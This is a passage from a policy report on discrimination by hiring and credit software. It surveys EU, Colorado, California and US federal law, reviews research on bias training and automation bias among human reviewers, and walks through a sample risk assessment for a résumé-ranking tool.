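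Most private employers are exempt. The law firm Freshfields explains that the duty falls on public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. A bank will therefore need an assessment for software that scores loan applicants, but normally not for software that screens its job applicants.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation entered into force six days earlier and moved the date for hiring and credit systems to 2 December 2027. The European Union attributed the delay mainly to the late arrival of technical standards that developers need in order to comply, and to delays in setting up the national authorities that will supervise them.

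The postponement also enlarges a gap in the act's coverage. The high-risk duties will apply to a system on the market before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. The preamble extends this exemption to later copies of the same type and model. An employer could therefore buy a screening product in 2029 and have none of these duties, if the developer first sold it before December 2027 and has not significantly changed the design since. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

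The effect of the exemption depends on what counts as a significant change. Developers of hiring software update their models often, so many products may lose the exemption quickly. But the rule gives developers a reason to launch before the deadline and to avoid redesigning a product afterwards, even if that would make it fairer.

### Colorado

Colorado's 2024 act, Senate Bill 24-205, came closer than most American laws to the advice that Zuiderveen Borgesius gave in 2018. It would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have needed a risk management programme and impact assessments.

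Colorado postponed the act, and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to challenge it in April 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Governor Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 (Colorado Department of Law, 2026, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules*). According to the law firm Davis Polk, the replacement omits the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments, among other requirements. The enacted text contains no duty of care (Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Bill 26-189*), although some news reports have said that the duty survives.

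The new act covers software that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision, such as one about a job or a loan. Software meets this test if its output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The act does not cover tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review.

Suppose a lender in Colorado uses a scoring model and refuses an applicant in February 2027. Before using the model, the lender must tell the applicant that it uses such software, which it can do with a prominent public notice near the application form. Within thirty days of the refusal, it must explain the decision and the software's role in plain language. It must also tell the applicant what rights they have and how to find out more, including the software's name and the kinds of personal data it used.

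The applicant can then have the lender correct factual errors in the data the model used, such as a wrong income figure, but not opinions, predictions or scores. The applicant can also ask for "meaningful human review", which the lender must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". For at least three years after the decision, the lender must keep records that show it complied.

The act defines meaningful human review quite strictly. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and training in how to conduct the review. They must consider the available, relevant primary evidence and must not default to the software's output. They must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind it. These requirements directly address automation bias, at least on paper.

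However, review on request gives limited protection against accidental discrimination. It happens after the harm, and only for people who ask. The reviewer also looks at one case at a time, so they may find each refusal reasonable and never notice that the model refuses a disproportionate share of women. The act does not require the lender to check its approval rates by group.

Enforcement may also be weak. Only the attorney general can enforce the act's new duties, and affected people cannot sue over breaches. Until 2030, an organisation normally has sixty days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, but this does not apply to knowing or repeated violations. For the first year, the legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement the act, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

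Ordinary anti-discrimination law may therefore matter more. The Colorado General Assembly expressly preserved it, and complying with the new act is no defence to a discrimination claim. Both developers and deployers may be liable, in proportion to their fault.

The attorney general must adopt rules on the disclosures and on human review by 1 January 2027. The attorney general's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* dates the first draft to 11 August 2026. A revised draft followed on 6 October and a public hearing on 26 October. The rules still appeared to be in draft in early December.

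The main open question is when software "materially influences" a decision that a person formally takes. The August draft offered two tests, which the legal blog Byte Back (2026) compared. Both presume material influence in certain circumstances and let the organisation rebut this by showing that the person exercised independent judgement. They differ mainly in how hard this is to show. If it were easy, an employer could avoid the act by having a recruiter sign off on each ranking.

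Business groups want narrower rules and more time. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the presumption goes beyond the act. Crenshaw also asked for at least twelve months between the publication of the final rules and the date their duties take effect. The attorney general has so far promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other groups jointly asked for stronger rules.

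The attorney general's office and the Chamber of Commerce both treat 1 January 2027 as the date the new act takes effect. Mills reported in October that enforcement was suspended because of xAI's lawsuit, but that suit was against the 2024 act, and later legal commentary also uses the 2027 date. Employers and lenders would be unwise to count on a suspension.

### Other states

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions apply from the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) found that they cover fewer organisations than Colorado's act but give people more rights. They apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, and only to software that substantially replaces human decision-making. The regulations do not apply if a person who understands the software's output reviews it along with other relevant information and has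 the authority to change the decision.

Where the regulations do apply, the business must give notice before using the software and let people either opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for hiring: an employer does not have to offer either choice if it uses the software solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. Employers can hardly rely on this exception without testing their software, so they have an incentive to test. The regulations also require a written risk assessment, with a deadline of 31 December 2027 for uses that began before 2026.

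Separate California regulations have applied to employment since October 2025. They confirm that the state's ban on discrimination covers automated systems and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. Employers do not have to test for bias, but a court hearing a discrimination case may consider whether they did, how good and how recent the tests were, and how they responded to the results. Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, passed in 2026, also allows anti-bias testing to count as evidence.

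This approach rewards testing without requiring it, because an employer with a good record of testing has a better defence than one that never tested. Its weakness is that a test can also produce evidence against the employer, particularly if it finds a gap between groups and the employer does nothing about it.

Illinois's House Bill 3773, in force since January 2026, bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating on the basis of a protected characteristic, and from using postcodes as a proxy for one. It also requires employers to tell workers when they use AI in employment decisions. New York City's Local Law 144 is unusual in requiring a yearly bias audit for some hiring software.

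### US federal law

No US federal statute sets out general safeguards for hiring and credit software. Organisations felt pressure to adopt them largely because they could be held liable for disparate impact, the US term for indirect discrimination. The federal government has been moving away from this form of liability since 2025.

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order also told agencies to make enforcing this liability a low priority. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment law, decided to close complaints based only on disparate impact.

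However, an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991, and workers can still sue. A claimant must first show that a particular practice, such as a screening test, disadvantages a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the claimant can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. An employer that relaxes its precautions because the federal agency has stepped back therefore risks being sued by workers.

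The change in lending goes further. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in all kinds of credit, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. For decades, Regulation B recognised an "effects test", under which a lender's neutral-looking policy could break the rules because of its effects. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal credit regulator, removed the test effective 21 July 2026. Opponents have sued to overturn the new rule.

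Direct discrimination in lending remains illegal, including the deliberate use of a proxy for race. Mortgage lenders must also comply with the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court interpreted in 2015 as covering disparate impact. The gap in federal law is therefore widest for credit unrelated to housing, such as credit cards and car loans. Some states forbid indirect discrimination in credit themselves.

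Lenders must still send adverse action notices. A lender that refuses an application normally has to notify the applicant within thirty days and either give the specific principal reasons or explain how to obtain them. Under Regulation B, the lender has to name the factors that counted against the applicant, such as high existing debts, even if it uses a complicated model. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires another notice when the refusal draws on a credit report, so that the applicant can obtain the report and dispute errors in it.

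These notices help people who were refused because of a mistake. They are much less useful for finding accidental discrimination, because an applicant who learns that "length of residence" counted against them cannot tell whether that factor excludes one racial group more than another. Colorado's act has a similar limitation. It lets lenders meet its disclosure duties with their federal notices if those notices contain the required information.

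### Should organisations answer for effects they did not intend?

The argument for liability goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court decision. A power company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on general tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers far more often than white workers, and the company could not show that they were related to job performance. The court held that good intentions did not excuse such requirements.

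This argument is stronger for software, because so much of the discrimination software causes is accidental. If the law forbids only direct discrimination, a bank can legally keep its model even when a less discriminatory one would predict default just as well. The bank also has little reason to look for a better model, since it is safer not knowing whether one exists.

Opponents reply that a difference in outcomes is poor evidence of wrongdoing, because groups may differ in education, income or debts for reasons that an employer or lender did not cause and cannot repair. According to the executive order, the threat of liability pushes organisations to consider race and balance their results, which is itself unequal treatment. The fear has some basis. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because it worried about a disparate-impact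 claim by Black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled that by doing so the city had discriminated against the candidates who had passed.

Apart from whether the effects test is good policy, there is a legal dispute over whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act authorises it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau concluded that Congress had never authorised the test in lending because, unlike Title VII, the Act does not mention disparate impact. Defenders of the test answer that when Congress amended the Act in the 1970s, its committees referred to the *Griggs* approach with approval.

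The policy case for some liability seems stronger than the case against it. The law allows gaps that an organisation can justify, so the objection about balancing is not decisive. Developers can also compare alternative models before anyone applies, which avoids the problem in New Haven, where the city changed the outcome after it knew who had passed. The opponents are right that the standard is vague, and a cautious employer may give up a good selection method to avoid a lawsuit.

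### Are compulsory assessments worth their cost?

Supporters of compulsory assessments point out that only the organisation can see how its system treats different groups, and that it may prefer not to check. An assessment forces it to consider who could be harmed before the system goes into use, when changes are cheapest. The European version is also fairly modest in form. It covers six items, deployers can reuse earlier work, and the European Commission's AI Office must supply a template.

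Critics object to both the expense and the results of these requirements. The European Union acknowledged in 2026 that the AI Act had created a heavier compliance burden than expected. Xenidis, who supports stronger protection, accepts that proper safeguards may be expensive. The cost is also proportionally higher for small employers, since one with a single vacancy may need much the same expertise as a large employer with thousands.

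Another objection is that an organisation can complete an assessment without finding out whether its system discriminates. The European list requires a deployer to describe the risks to each affected group, but not to measure its own approval rates or reject a system that performs badly. A lender could meet the requirement by carefully describing the risks of a model it had never tested for discrimination.

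Neither side has good figures on the costs and benefits of compulsory impact assessments. Crenshaw complained that Colorado's Department of Law had not published any quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses. Those rules implement an act that does not require impact assessments, so even a good estimate would not show whether requiring them is worthwhile. The benefits are even harder to estimate, because they depend on how many problems an assessment finds and how many of them the organisation fixes.

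The cost of an assessment is easiest to justify where one system affects many people, as with a large lender's credit model or screening software that hundreds of employers share. By that reasoning, the EU's rule is hard to defend, because it requires the assessment from a small lender but exempts a private employer that screens a million applicants a year.

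## Does training staff reduce discrimination?

A short course costs far less than an impact assessment, and neither the EU's weakened literacy duty nor Colorado's new act demands much training.

Training can increase people's knowledge, shift their attitudes or change their behaviour, such as the code they write or the applicants they choose. Applicants benefit only if behaviour changes. Many researchers have measured only attitudes, which requires just a questionnaire at the end of the course. Those who measured behaviour mostly found weaker and less consistent effects, though a few found encouraging results.

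### What staff need to learn

Managers and lawyers decide whether to buy or build a system, what it should predict and when it is ready to use. They mainly need awareness, which was Zuiderveen Borgesius's first recommendation in 2018. A course for them would use cases such as St George's to explain how software can discriminate by accident. It would also cover how direct and indirect discrimination differ and how to interpret an adverse impact ratio. Afterwards, a manager should be able to challenge a proposal to define good employees as those who are rarely late.

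People who build systems need technical skills as well. A data scientist may know that software can discriminate, but not how to check whether a training sample contains too few older workers, or what to do if it does. One remedy is reweighting, which makes each case from an underrepresented group count for more in training. A course for builders would teach such corrections, how to look for proxies, and how to compare a model's errors between groups.

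Recruiters and loan officers who review a system's recommendations need to guard against both automation bias and algorithm aversion, the reluctance to follow a computer's advice even when it is right. A reviewer who rejects good advice can bring back a bias that the software would have removed.

Some of the most concrete suggestions for such a course come from medicine. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that doctors make their own assessment first, check for evidence that contradicts the software, and practise with deliberately wrong recommendations. Recruiters could similarly read each résumé and note a decision before they open the ranking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how well a system performs. These suggestions are proposals rather than results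 from trials.

### Awareness training for managers

Learning about algorithmic bias can affect managers' decisions, but not always for the better. In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (2020), participants acted as managers and decided whether to adopt AI in a hiring case and a lending case. Those who read arguments that bias in AI is inescapable tended to abandon the AI in favour of human review, even when the AI would have narrowed the gaps between groups. Arguments that compared AI with existing human decisions had the opposite effect.

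Participants decided an imaginary case, so real managers may behave differently. Still, the experiment suggests that a course that covers only scandals could lead an employer to reject software that is fairer than its recruiters. Managers also need to know how much their current process discriminates.

Much more evidence exists on diversity training, which employers have offered for decades. These courses cover people's own biases, while AI awareness training covers software, but both are based on the assumption that people who know about a bias will act against it.

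*Best practices or best guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) compared three approaches to increasing the share of women and Black people in management, using federal data on the workforces of 708 private US workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Some employers made particular people responsible for diversity. Others tried to reduce managers' bias through training and feedback, or to reduce the isolation of women and minority employees through mentoring and networks. Assigning responsibility led to the broadest increases, while training and feedback were the least effective. Training worked better in organisations that had also assigned responsibility.

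The same three researchers published a study of 829 companies in 2007. According to Raconteur's *How behaviourally designed training leads to more diverse hiring*, they found that training had no positive effect in the average workplace.

These comparisons cover long periods and measure an outcome that matters to employees, but they are not experiments. A company that gives someone responsibility for diversity may care more about it than a company that buys a course. Some employers may introduce training because they already have a problem, which would make the training look less effective than it is.

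Chang, Milkman and colleagues (2019) avoided this difficulty in *The mixed effects of online diversity training* by assigning employees to courses at random. A large international organisation invited 10,983 salaried employees to take a voluntary online course of about an hour, and 3,016 took part. Some received training about bias, while a control group took a similar course on active listening and making colleagues feel safe to speak up.

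The bias course, which was better than many employers offer, explained how stereotypes work and affect decisions at work. Participants then took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories, such as women with careers. A faster response to one pairing than another suggests a stronger mental association. After getting their results, they learned strategies for overcoming stereotypes and practised them on workplace scenarios.

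In a questionnaire at the end of the course, participants who had taken the bias course expressed more support for women, by about 0.15 standard deviations, and were more willing to admit that they were as biased as other people. They also reported stronger intentions to include women at work. The improvements in support and intentions came mainly from employees outside the United States, who had started with less supportive attitudes.

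The researchers measured behaviour over the following months through three workplace programmes with no visible connection to the course. Employees could invite colleagues to informal mentoring over coffee, nominate someone for an award and volunteer to talk to a new employee. The course had no significant overall effect on how employees treated women in any of these programmes.

The bias course did affect some groups. For every five women in the United States assigned to it, one additional woman received an invitation to coffee, mostly because women who took the course sought out senior colleagues as mentors. US employees also nominated more colleagues from racial minorities for awards, but the increase came from employees who belonged to minorities themselves. Men and white employees, whom an employer would presumably most want to influence, changed little.

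None of the three programmes involved hiring or promotion, and the experiment covered one organisation. But the result fits the wider literature. *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail* cites a meta-analysis of 260 samples in which awareness training changed attitudes but not behaviour. Kalev and Dobbin (2024) also find the research record unpromising. They point out that the courses in these studies are the best case, because psychologists designed them from past research and ran them carefully.

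Health care has a similar gap between what courses aim to do and what researchers measure. *The nature and validity of implicit bias training for health care providers*, a systematic review, found that only five studies (6.5%) measured changes in health workers' behaviour and none measured effects on patients. Only seven of the studies were randomised trials, and three of these found a significant change in attitudes or behaviour.

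### Why attitudes can change while behaviour does not

Some of the measured change in attitudes may not be real, because people who have just spent an hour learning about bias know which answers the organiser wants. Chang and colleagues could not rule out that participants gave those answers to make a good impression.

A real change in attitude may not be enough to change behaviour. Chang and colleagues suggest that people develop an attitude, then form an intention, and only then act. A manager who doubts that women face discrimination may leave a course less doubtful but still not ready to act, while one who already believed it may need only a reminder. This would explain why attitudes changed most in the less supportive groups, while behaviour changed most in the more supportive ones.

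People may also want to be fair but not know how. A biased judgement usually feels like an ordinary one, such as an impression that one candidate would "fit in" better. *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail* therefore favours courses that teach specific strategies. It describes training by Devine and colleagues that treats bias as a habit to break. Participants learn, for example, to replace a stereotypical thought with a neutral one and to imagine people who contradict the stereotype. Two years later, the share of women among new hires in the university departments that took part had risen by about 18 percentage points.

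Training can also be counterproductive. Dobbin and Kalev (2018) argue in *Why Doesn't Diversity Training Work?* that telling people to suppress stereotypes tends to bring those stereotypes to mind. Training may also make employees complacent. Dobbin and Kalev cite an experiment by Castilla and Benard in which participants did not restrain their own gender biases after hearing that their employer did not discriminate. Recruiters might react similarly if told that their software has passed a bias audit, though the experiment did not involve software.

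### Do trained engineers write fairer code?

Engineers might be easier to train than managers, because many causes of bias in a model have a technical solution. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Biased Programmers?*, an experiment with about 400 machine learning engineers. Most were taking an intensive course at a large research university, where the task was a graded assignment. Another 60 were freelancers with more experience.

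Each engineer had to write a program that predicted people's mathematical ability from the kind of biographical information found in a job application. The training data came from an international survey of adult skills run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The engineers then applied their programs to 20,000 new people, whose actual test scores the researchers knew. The researchers used these 8.2 million predictions to measure the quality of the code. They also tested the programs on pairs of people who were identical except for their sex, to see whether the predictions differed.

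They randomly divided the engineers into four groups:

- The control group received flawed data, in which some kinds of people were missing or underrepresented.
- Another group received representative data.
- The reminder group received the flawed data and a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The advice group received the flawed data, the reminder and a plain-language paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

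Within each group, the researchers also varied the rewards for good performance.

According to *Biased Programmers?*, the flawed sample consisted of people who matched common expectations about who is good at mathematics. A real employer that has only ever hired such people may have a similar sample.

Biased predictions came mainly from biased training data, and engineers who received representative data produced less biased programs. About a third of this benefit arose because those engineers worked harder and responded more strongly to rewards. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that an extra hour of work achieves more when the data are good.

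The reminder made programs more accurate, but mostly by reducing variance rather than bias. Bias here means error in a consistent direction, such as underestimating women's scores. Variance means scattered errors that may be too high for one person and too low for the next. Reducing variance makes predictions more reliable but leaves a consistent disadvantage in place. An organisation that checked only overall accuracy could therefore wrongly conclude that its reminder had made a model fairer.

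Engineers who understood the technical advice reduced bias, but most engineers did not follow it, and the advice group produced worse programs overall than the reminder group. An organisation could offer more practice, or build the correction into the software tools so that engineers do not have to remember it. The experiment did not test either option.

Most of these engineers were early in their careers, and those on the university course had an average of 1.2 years of work experience. They also worked alone on a single task. A company's data scientists might follow advice more often if colleagues checked their work. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a technical guide will change how people build models.

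### Do diverse teams build fairer systems?

Zuiderveen Borgesius also recommended hiring a more diverse workforce, partly in the hope that people from disadvantaged groups would notice problems that others miss. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased code. Engineers whose implicit association tests showed a weaker link between men and careers did no better.

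Diversity did help when the researchers combined programs. Two men's programs were more likely to make the same mistakes than a man's and a woman's. Averaging predictions helps most when the errors differ, because an error that is too high can offset one that is too low. If two programs are equally accurate, the standard formula is:

variance of the averaged error = variance of one program's error × (1 + correlation) ÷ 2

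Averaging halves the variance when the correlation is 0, but achieves nothing when it is 1, because the programs then always make the same errors. An organisation gets this benefit only if it combines its engineers' work, which hiring a diverse team does not ensure. The formula covers only scattered errors, so averaging would not remove a bias that both programs share.

Only about 5% of the engineers in the experiment were Black or Latino, so it provides little evidence about those groups in particular. The researchers also chose what the software should predict, so the experiment could not detect any benefit of having a diverse team make that decision. A diverse team might be most useful at that stage, before anyone writes code.

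### Can reviewers resist biased recommendations?

Better engineering cannot remove every problem, so many organisations rely on recruiters and loan officers to catch the rest. In the University of Washington experiment *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) examined how well people do this. The 528 participants were US residents recruited online, and many had little hiring experience.

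In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were similarly qualified, of whom two were white and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian. The fifth was clearly unsuitable, so the researchers could exclude rounds in which people were not paying attention. Anyone who chose three qualified candidates had to favour one racial group. The researchers measured which group participants favoured, with and without recommendations from a simulated AI.

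Participants favoured white and non-white candidates about equally often when they had no AI recommendations or balanced ones. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices closely matched its bias. When it recommended only one racial group for a high-status job, they favoured that group about 90% of the time. This happened whether the bias matched common stereotypes or contradicted them. Even people who called the recommendations poor often followed them. Neither previous hiring experience nor knowing that employers use AI noticeably protected participants from this influence.

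The experiment also included something close to a short training exercise. Half the participants took an implicit association test about race and social status before choosing candidates, and the others took it afterwards. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reported that bias fell by 13% when the test came first and suggested that companies might include such tests in hiring training.

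Participants who took the test first made less stereotypical choices, and their preference for Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs was about 13% higher. This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons between groups was. For Asian candidates, the difference came from participants choosing them less often for low-status jobs.

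The result also does not establish that the test made people more resistant to the software. The test shifted choices away from stereotypes, but more resistant people would follow biased recommendations less often whether or not those recommendations matched stereotypes. If an AI favours Black candidates for high-status jobs, a shift away from stereotypes could lead people to follow its recommendations more often. Wilson and colleagues did not report a significant change in how strongly participants followed the AI.

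Professionals might be more careful than online volunteers. The European Commission's in-house scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, tested this with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

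The applicants were real people who had completed a simple task. In the hiring version, they added up as many sets of numbers as possible in five minutes. In the lending version, they received money that tripled and decided how much to return. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. They earned more if the applicants they chose had solved more sums or returned more money.

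Some professionals decided without AI, while others saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used sex and nationality or a "fair" AI that left both out. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the AI users which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the one for Germans remained. With the generic AI, professionals discriminated against women and Italians. The warning did not help enough to prevent this, and they followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. The experiment had no group that used the generic AI without a warning, so it cannot show whether the warning helped a little.

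The professionals often departed from the AI's recommendations, so automation bias was not the main problem here. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the recommendation. They partly followed their own preferences, which affected their choices about as much with the AI as without it. A course that taught them only to distrust software might therefore have left some applicants worse off, especially with the fair AI.

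The researchers later interviewed 13 participants, who saw themselves as representatives of their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even if those conflicted with their own idea of fairness. The participants also asked for guidance on when to override a recommendation, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend training people who oversee AI, combined with clear rules on overriding it and regular monitoring of the results. EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission team that applies research to policy, concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

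Participants in this experiment relied weakly on AI, while those in the American one copied it closely. The difference may come from who took part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks that resembled their own work. Online participants are often paid by the task and have little reason to check each recommendation. Kaya and Bogers found that Danish recruiters partly corrected their software's imbalance, but note that direct comparisons of human, automated and combined decisions are still scarce.

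Expertise does not fully protect against automation bias, however. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct assessments fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, so these figures do not predict performance with a real product. The experiment concerned medical errors, not discrimination, but it suggests that years of practice reduce automation bias without removing it, and a short course is unlikely to do more.

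A more recent study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with the general public. The rate of automation bias, measured by how often people followed incorrect advice, was 3.9% among cadets and 9.0% among the public. But the cadets did not seem correspondingly more willing to accept correct advice. Their training may explain the lower rate, but so may the academy's selection of students. If training is the cause, it seems to have protected them against one mistake a reviewer can make, following incorrect advice, but not against the other, rejecting correct advice.

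### Are the courses too short and too general?

Supporters of training can reply that many of these results come from poor courses. A recruiter who takes a general course in January may have forgotten it when she shortlists candidates in June, and the course may never have covered shortlisting. If so, the evidence counts against generic courses but not training in general.

Arslan, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this reply in *Behaviorally designed training leads to more diverse hiring*, an experiment at a telecommunications and engineering company with about 100,000 employees. Some managers received a link to a seven-minute video just before they chose whom to interview. In the video, two senior executives said that the company valued diversity and told managers to judge candidates on skills and to think about which perspectives their team lacked. Other managers received a similar video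 about building effective teams that did not mention diversity, and a control group received nothing.

The results covered 10,433 vacancies handled by 3,385 managers in the second half of 2022. The researchers counted every manager assigned to a video, including those who never watched it. The diversity video raised the chance that a shortlist included a woman by 3.0 percentage points, or 12%. It had no significant effect on whether a woman got the job.

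The effects were larger for applicants from outside the country where the job was based. The chance that a shortlist included such an applicant rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the chance that the company hired one rose by 2.1 points, or 20%. The video about effective teams had no significant effect compared with no video. The researchers had intended to study race and ethnicity but could not obtain the data. They had not planned the analysis by nationality, so that result needs confirmation.

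This is good evidence that a short course can change real decisions. A seven-minute video changed shortlists when an hour-long course elsewhere had changed little, which weakens the idea that courses fail mainly because they are too short. The video's timing and its focus on one decision may both have mattered, or managers may simply have done what senior leaders asked. Arslan and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

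The experiment measured who got shortlisted and hired, not whether managers discriminated. More women on shortlists could mean managers had overlooked qualified women before, or they now gave extra weight to being a woman. An employer that copies the video has to avoid encouraging managers to prefer someone because of a protected characteristic, since that preference could be direct discrimination.

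A broader review, *Interventions to Reduce Implicit Bias in High-Stakes Professional Judgements* (Merla, Gabbert and Scott, 2025), supports focusing on the moment of decision. It examined 38 studies from workplaces, courts, health care and education, all of which measured decisions and not just attitudes. Interventions that changed the decision process had a strong effect in 14 of 18 studies, compared with 7 of 18 for those that tried to change the decision-maker.

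One of these process changes required assessors to decide how much weight to give each criterion before reading any applications. This removed the preference for one sex that male assessors otherwise showed. A short on-screen reminder about age bias also narrowed or closed the gap in ratings between older and younger applicants. The reminder counts as an intervention aimed at the person, but it resembles a process change because assessors see it while they are deciding.

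These totals call for caution because they count every study equally, regardless of size. Many of the studies used simplified simulations, and only about 16% followed participants for a week or longer. In one study of training on how to judge Arab and Moroccan job applicants, the improvement had faded after three months. Only two of the 38 studies found strong effects in real professional work.

One of those two was a training programme for police officers that took about 12 hours. It combined classroom teaching with realistic simulations, in which officers practised specific techniques and received immediate feedback. Their conduct with the public improved, and complaints of discrimination fell over the ten months of monitoring. Policing is very different from reading résumés, but the programme provided the practice and feedback that the European professionals lacked. Such a programme is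 costly because it needs instructors, simulation equipment and officers' time.

The reply about poor courses is therefore partly right. Training can change behaviour if it concerns a specific decision and comes just before it, or if people practise and get feedback. But no study here has shown that a course makes recruiters or loan officers better at catching discrimination by software. Shortlisting more women after seven minutes of encouragement is also a different task from noticing that a ranking disadvantages them, which a reviewer can hardly see from single cases.

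An organisation can test its own course at modest cost. It could randomly choose half of its recruiters to train first, then give all of them the same practice cases, some with correct recommendations and some with biased ones. If the course works, the trained half should reject more of the biased recommendations without rejecting more of the correct ones. Repeating the exercise with new cases three months later would show how much of the effect lasted.

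## How does a multidisciplinary risk assessment work, and does it find the problems?

In a risk assessment, people from several disciplines examine the whole system rather than individual cases, preferably before the organisation uses it on anyone. They record the results in an impact assessment.

### One assessment from start to finish

Suppose a retail chain receives 20,000 applications a year for 300 jobs as trainee store managers. Its recruiters read résumés in the order they arrive and stop when they have enough good candidates. The head of human resources proposes software that would rank all the résumés. A data scientist, an employment lawyer, a recruiter and two people who recently applied for the job meet to assess the idea.

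The chain is fictional, but most of the steps come from two published guides. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) sets out a general method for assessing the risks AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The UK government's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024) is for employers that buy hiring software.

The group first asks what the software is for and whether the chain needs it. HUDERIA has "zero questions" for this, such as whether existing processes could solve the problem better and whether the organisation has enough staff and money to control the risks. The chain could instead replace the résumé with a few questions about the job, or hire more recruiters. It should also measure how its current process treats different groups of applicants, because recruiters who stop reading early may already disadvantage some people.

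The group then lists the people the software could affect. The list should cover groups defined by sex, race, age and disability, and by combinations of these, such as older women. It should also include people with foreign qualifications, long career gaps or poor internet access. HUDERIA recommends paying particular attention to people who face a higher risk of harm, would suffer more from it or have little influence over the design.

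The next step is to examine the data and the prediction target. The chain has records of 900 past trainees, and the data scientist suggests predicting who stayed for two years without a break. That target would count anyone who took a long maternity leave as a failure. The records also include very few people over fifty.

When the group lists possible harms, it needs to describe who would lose what, and why, because an entry like "bias against women" is too vague to act on. For example, the group might write that the model learns people with career gaps tend to leave early, so it ranks mothers too low to get an interview.

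Under HUDERIA, the severity of a harm depends on its scale (how serious it is), its scope (how many people it affects and for how long) and its reversibility. A lost interview matters a great deal to the applicant, may happen to hundreds of people a year and is hard to reverse once the chain has filled the job. The group also estimates how likely each harm is, but this is mostly guesswork until somebody tests the software.

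A common shortcut is to rate both on a scale from 1 to 5 and multiply them:

risk score = severity × likelihood

Under this formula, a rare fault that shuts out every blind applicant scores 5 × 1 = 5. An almost certain delay of one day also scores 1 × 5 = 5. HUDERIA does not prescribe a formula, and it suggests considering both grave harms to a few people and mild harms to many. The score can help sort a long list, but the group should not set priorities by it alone.

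For each harm, the group chooses a measure. HUDERIA's order of preference is to avoid the harm, reduce it, restore the person to their earlier position, and only then compensate them. Changing the target would avoid a harm altogether. Considering a wrongly rejected applicant for the next vacancy would restore some of what they lost. Part of the finished assessment might look like this:

| Possible harm | Severity | Likelihood | Measure | Owner |
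|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target treats maternity leave as leaving, so the model ranks women too low | High, with hundreds of lost interviews a year | High | Predict results in the end-of-training test instead | Data scientist |
| The software misreads unusual résumé layouts, including some that disabled applicants use | High for each person, but few people | Unknown | Test sample résumés and accept applications by telephone | Head of recruitment |
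| Recruiters ignore everyone below the top of the ranking | Medium | High | Have recruiters also read 200 random résumés from further down | Head of recruitment |

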